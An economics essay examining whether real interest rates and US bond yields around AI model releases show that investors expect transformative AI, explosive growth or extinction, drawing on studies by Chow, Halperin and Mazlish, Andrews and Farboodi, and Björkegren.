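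A third study looked at Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that cuts life expectancy to about 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In the United States, people who expect to die sooner also tend to save less, even when researchers account for their attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social background.

The study of the AIDS treatment is the most useful of these because it measured saving directly. The Huntington's result is weaker evidence about interest rates, because college pays off over a long career, and someone who expects a short one may skip it and put the money into something else, perhaps for their family. Extinction should reduce saving more than an individual's death does, since it leaves no family to inherit the money. But the people in these studies were responding to a diagnosis, a treatment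 or information about their own lives, and people may respond far less to a disputed forecast about AI.

Evidence from the Cold War doesn't settle whether extinction risk would raise interest rates. "AGI and the EMH" mentions studies in which people who were more afraid of nuclear war saved less, but according to the 2023 paper, the link in American surveys runs the other way. Many people might also survive a nuclear war, so fear of one could increase precautionary saving.

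### Growth and interest rates in the past

In their first historical test, Chow and colleagues compared the yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. They advised against taking the pattern literally, but if it were, the American 10-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 would imply growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade.

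There is much less evidence than the number of dots on the charts suggests. The American data begin in 1999, so by 2022 only about four yields could be compared with the next 20 years of growth, and those 20-year periods overlapped almost completely. Chow and colleagues acknowledged this and added that growth in the four countries tends to move together.

Their 2023 paper uses a larger dataset, with professional forecasts of growth and inflation over the next ten years from up to 89 countries. Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, one percentage point more expected growth was associated with a real interest rate about 0.6 points higher. Subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields allowed them to include many more countries, but the figure was then only 0.19. They put more trust in a comparison of how growth forecasts and interest rates changed over time, which gave an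 average of 0.53 points, about half of what the Ramsey rule predicts with σ = 1.

Expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in interest rates among inflation-linked bonds, and about 1% when the authors compared rate levels in the larger sample. They concluded that the link was real but that many other things also affect rates.

Other economists have found a weak or negative link. Andrews and Farboodi list five such studies, including those by James Hamilton and colleagues in 2016 and Kenneth Rogoff and colleagues in 2024. They note that the studies used shorter-term interest rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both. The June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper, by contrast, finds that medium-term real rates are higher when people expect faster growth and when growth is later faster.

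Both differences could matter. When a central bank raises short-term rates to fight inflation, growth slows, so high rates and low growth appear together even if faster growth raises rates in the long run. Estimates of expected inflation that rely on past inflation can also be badly wrong. In September 2023, inflation in the United States was 3.7%, but professional forecasters expected 2.7% over the next year. Using the past figure would have put the real interest rate one percentage point too low. Chow and colleagues have good reasons to prefer their measures, but these cover only a few decades.

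Growth and interest rates may also have fallen together for other reasons. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, list several common explanations for the long fall in real rates before the pandemic, including slower productivity growth, ageing populations, cheaper machinery and heavy saving in emerging economies. An ageing population can both slow growth and increase saving, so growth and interest rates could fall together even if expecting to be richer didn't make people save less. Chow and colleagues replied that growth of 30% a year would overwhelm all these other influences.

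Faster growth can also raise interest rates by making firms want to borrow more. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expects AI to have this effect and to reduce household saving. Halperin agreed in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview, that borrowing to build data centres was probably already pushing rates up. This strengthens the case that an AI boom would raise rates, but it means the historical correlation doesn't prove that savers look ahead. The borrowing effect also doesn't apply to extinction risk, since firms have no reason to borrow to build factories if nobody will be alive to use them.

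Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's current chair, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, have disagreed with Barr, arguing that AI will lower costs and inflation so much that the central bank can keep real interest rates lower for some time. Good news about AI could even reduce borrowing at first, if firms delay investing until they know which technology to buy.

If the average estimate of 0.53 held far outside past experience, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 percentage points. That is around half of what the original essay predicted, but it would still be impossible to miss. A rise from 2% to 5% would add only about 1.6 points. Halperin said in the interview that 5% growth would be astounding but hard to detect from interest rates.

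## What does the rise in real interest rates since 2022 show?

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish thought real interest rates were far too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI. Rates have risen a good deal since. The table shows the yield on 30-year TIPS.

| Date | US 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| Start of 2022 | about −0.4% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% |
| December 2025 | 2.6% |
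| February 2026 | 2.5% |
| Mid-July 2026 | 3.05% |
| August 2026 auction | 2.973% |
| 24 September 2026 | about 2.95% |

The December and February figures are monthly averages from ALFRED, an archive of official data (*Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). The September figure comes from an investment newsletter (Kotok, 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*). The 10-year real rate was 2.95% on 3 December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*), so the 30-year rate was probably still around 3%.

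Real interest rates have risen by about 3.4 percentage points in total. 2 points of that came during 2022, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November of that year. Rates have risen by about 1.4 points since then. In the original model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points and a 45% chance adds about 3. Even if investors had ignored AI until the end of 2022 and it explained all of the 1.4-point rise since, they would now be assuming roughly a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2043. A 50% chance within ten years would have added 6.5 points.

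Today's real interest rate of 3% is close to the 2.8% the model gives with no prospect of AI, but that means little, because Chow and colleagues trusted the model's predicted changes more than its levels. And the rise since 2022 reflects everything that has affected the economy, not just AI.

### Inflation, war and government debt

The usual explanation for the 2022 rise is that inflation surged and the Federal Reserve stopped buying bonds and quickly raised short-term rates. In a March 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin said the 30-year real rate was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thought monetary policy and the fight against inflation had probably pushed up long-term rates since the pandemic.

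Monetary policy can't easily explain the whole rise. A 30-year rate is roughly the average of the short-term rates investors expect over those 30 years, plus compensation for risk. If the Federal Reserve keeps short-term real rates two percentage points higher for three years, that average rises by only 0.2 points. A larger rise needs a cause that investors expect to last, or one that makes them demand more compensation for holding long bonds.

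Government borrowing could do either. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reports in *Progress and peril* (2026) that deficits in advanced economies, excluding interest payments and the effects of the business cycle, have averaged 1.9% of output since 2022, up from 1.1% over the previous two decades.

The rise in 2026 came after war broke out between the United States and Iran in late February. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the increase in 10-year yields between 27 February and late September was in real yields, not expected inflation. In mid-March, *Chaos of war bolsters 10-year real yield heading into this week's auction* (Enna, 2026) blamed the rise on government borrowing to pay for the war, and also pointed to the cost of refunding tariffs to companies. The BIS economists wrote that long-term yields rose as the conflict dragged on because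 investors expected central banks to keep rates high for longer and worried about public finances.

Bond prices in December fit this account. Consumer prices had risen 4.1% in the year to October, but the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked 10-year yields implied average inflation of only about 2.1% over the next decade. Investors apparently expected the Federal Reserve to bring inflation down, which would require high real rates for a while.

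### Borrowing to build data centres

AI may have raised interest rates without anyone expecting explosive growth. The economist Tyler Cowen had forecast that AI would push real rates up, and in a 2026 Reuters column, Mike Dolan attributed higher rates to AI investment and productivity.

A company that can borrow at 6% will build a data centre if it expects to earn more than 6% from it. The company doesn't need a view on whether the economy will grow by 2% or 30% a year, and it may expect to earn this return by taking customers from its rivals. When several of the world's largest companies want to borrow at once, they compete for savings with governments, home buyers and other firms. The interest rate then rises until some borrowers decide not to borrow or people save more.

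According to the BIS report, the five largest cloud companies will spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026, and some are borrowing because their own cash doesn't cover it. Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion, which he believed was the largest ever from a company with a high credit rating.

The BIS economists suspect companies are racing because they think only a few will dominate the market. In their model of such a race, the industry as a whole can spend more than it earns back. They compare it to the American canal boom of the 1830s and the British railway boom of the 1840s, when a real breakthrough attracted more capital than the eventual profits justified. Neither boom brought growth close to 30% a year.

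Some economists think AI spending reveals expectations of high growth. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, in which the scale of AI investment and the industry's own forecasts together imply that people expect fast but very uncertain growth. But if companies are racing for market share, their spending is weaker evidence of the growth they expect.

Borrowing for data centres probably explains only part of the rise in the 30-year rate. If this borrowing kept short-term real rates two percentage points higher for five years, it would raise their 30-year average by about a third of a percentage point.

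### Did the bet on higher rates pay?

Chow and colleagues suggested shorting long-dated TIPS, whose price falls when real rates rise. An investor who held this position from the end of 2022 to late September 2026 would have seen the real rate rise by about 1.35 percentage points. With a duration of 20 years, that implies a price fall of about 27%.

The investor doesn't keep all of this, because a short seller owes the lender of the bonds whatever the bonds pay. But the investor can put the money from the sale into short-term government debt, which paid roughly 4.5% a year over the period.

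| Item | Approximate share of the initial position |
|---|---|
| Fall in the price of the bonds | +27% |
| Real interest owed to the lender | −8% |
| Compensation for inflation owed to the lender | −13% |
| Interest earned on the sale proceeds | +17% |
| Profit before fees | +23% |

This rough estimate slightly overstates the gain because a bond's duration shrinks as its yield rises. The fees for borrowing LTPZ shares would reduce the gain more. At the rates the LessWrong commenter found, they would total 15% to 24% of the position over three and three-quarter years, which is most or all of the profit. A large institution that could borrow the bonds themselves cheaply would have done better.

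So the bet made money, at least for investors with low costs, but that doesn't show that the reason for making it was right. Someone who shorted the same bonds because of government deficits, or because they foresaw a war in the Middle East, would have made the same amount. An investor who was sure that markets would come to expect a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years was betting on a rise about five times as large as the one that occurred.

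To connect the rise with AI, one would want to see interest rates move when news about AI arrives.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) also fell, so lower expected inflation does not fully explain the drop.

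Yields tended to start falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release. That could be because the news leaked. Some outsiders get early access. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Many other things moved bond yields in those three years, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often falls this large would happen by chance. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured how yields moved around those dates. With windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the p-value was 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested, meaning that movements as extreme would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect. With 30 days on either side, the p-value was 0.13, too high to rule out chance by the usual standards.

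A second test keeps the real release dates but shifts the whole history of yields forwards or backwards in time, in case one lab's release prompts another's. Its results were weaker, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.15.

The evidence is stronger when the releases are split by how AI forecasts changed around them. For 17 releases, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and for the other 13 it moved later. The falls in yields were concentrated in the first group, where comparisons with random dates gave p-values of 0.007 for the shorter windows and 0.04 for the longer ones. Yields did not change significantly in the second group. In the shorter windows, yields also tended to fall more when the forecast shifted further toward an earlier date, but this pattern disappeared in the longer windows.

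Andrews and Farboodi tested the result in several ways. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, which could have distorted the average. Leaving out any single date made little difference, but leaving out certain pairs or trios made the result statistically insignificant. The result also held for longer-term bonds when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

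There are still two reasons for caution. First, the windows overlap heavily and cover most of the period, since 30 windows of 61 trading days total 1,830 days and the sample has only about 800. The regression can separate the effects of overlapping releases only by assuming that those effects add up. Second, Nvidia's share price did not react consistently to the same releases. It would be odd if investors learned enough about the future of AI from them to move the market for government debt but not the shares of the main supplier of AI chips, although Nvidia's price may already have reflected higher hopes for AI.

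### From "No" to "may take seriously"

The 2025 version of the study covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of Andrews and Farboodi's "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" under the one-word answer "No". In the abstract, Andrews and Farboodi wrote that, in a simple model, falling yields meant investors had lowered their growth expectations or now thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an economy without scarcity, were less likely.

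The 2026 version reports the same kind of fall but concludes that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. If they saw AI as just another product, new releases should not move the price of a 30-year government bond. This conclusion is compatible with the earlier one, because investors can pay attention to AI and still come to think a boom is less likely. But it does count against the objection that nobody in the bond market is thinking about AI.

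The simple model is close to the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate, g is growth, and ρ includes the yearly chance of an outcome that would make money irrelevant. Andrews and Farboodi estimated that the real interest rates investors expect more than ten years ahead fell by 0.098 percentage points per AI model release, relative to other dates. This could mean that investors lowered their estimate of that yearly chance by the same amount or, with σ = 2, lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points. Over all 30 releases, the reductions would total 2.93 points for the yearly chance or 1.47 points for growth.

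Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these numbers are surprisingly large. For the yearly chance of an extreme outcome to fall by 2.93 percentage points, investors must have put it at 2.93% or more beforehand. That is about as high as Cotra's forecast, at a time when the 30-year real rate was 1.6% and hardly any bond trader seems to have had a view on AGI.

Bond prices also give direct evidence that a lower chance of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary government bonds and TIPS would both be worthless after extinction, or in a world where everyone has everything they want. If investors came to think either outcome less likely, the prices of ordinary bonds and TIPS should rise by the same proportion. But long-term ordinary bonds rose more, which suggests that investors also lowered their expectations of inflation far into the future.

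### Safer government debt or more saving

Yields could also fall because good news about AI makes the US government more likely to raise enough revenue to cover its spending. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from official estimates that if annual productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue, while its mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth improves the budget because incomes and taxes rise quickly, while most spending on pensions and health care does not.

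They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. Yields on ordinary government bonds would then fall by about 0.7 points, though elsewhere in the same article they give 1.01 points for the same scenario. If the lower figure is right, an increase in expected growth of little more than 0.01 points would explain the 0.09-point fall they report around AI releases. The explanation is attractive because it requires only a tiny change of opinion, in the direction one would expect from good news.

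Andrews and Farboodi found little sign in other prices that investors had become less worried about the government's finances. Less worry should have made insurance against a US default cheaper, but its price mostly did not react. This test isn't decisive, because a government that borrows in its own currency may let inflation reduce the real value of its debts instead of defaulting, and default insurance doesn't cover that. But TIPS holders are protected against inflation, so a lower risk of inflation can't by itself explain why TIPS yields fell.

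In the other explanations, good news about AI makes people save more, which lowers interest rates. The extra saving comes from worried wage earners in Maresca's 2026 model and from wealthy households in Caballero's. In Caballero's model, the lower rates also help keep share prices and AI investment high.

None of these accounts explains why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the average probability rose by 1.3 points around the releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward, and by 0.5 points around those that pushed them back. Most of these changes date from 2022 and 2023, however, because the probability was above 95% from autumn 2023 and had little room to rise.

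### Open-weight models

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's sample are closed, meaning the companies keep their internal parameters, or weights, private. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. That paper's sample contains 24 closed and 23 open models released between late 2022 and August 2025.

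Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the closed releases, as before, but rose by roughly 0.1 points around the open ones. When both kinds were combined, the effect was about zero. The difference between open and closed releases was the most reliable result, but in some tests the rise around open releases was hard to tell apart from the general upward trend.

This is hard to explain by AI progress in general, because forecasts of when AGI would arrive moved in similar ways around both kinds of release. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, the distinction behind Andrews and Farboodi's strongest results. When Andrews and Farboodi reran their analysis with models from Meta and DeepSeek, most of them open, yields still fell mainly after good news, but the result was less significant.

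Investors may think open models spread the gains more widely, while closed models enrich a few companies. Open models may also lead many firms to borrow to buy their own computers. The release dates may instead have coincided with other market movements, a real possibility with so few releases.

### Falling around the news, rising overall

Björkegren calculated that, taken at face value, the 2025 estimates imply that AI releases in 2023 and 2024 left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would have been. Yet the 30-year real rate rose by about a point between the end of 2022 and December 2025. If the estimates are right, other forces must have pushed yields up by more than two points. If they overstate the effect, as the open-weight results suggest, those forces could have been weaker, but the releases still did not raise rates.

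The rise in real interest rates since 2022 is hard to read as investors gradually coming to expect explosive growth or extinction. If they were, yields should have risen among the most around AI releases that brought forecasts of AGI forward, but they fell. AI may still have pushed yields up somewhat on other days, for example when companies announced new data centres and the debt to pay for them. But those announcements raise the demand for savings whether or not investors expect the data centres to transform the economy.
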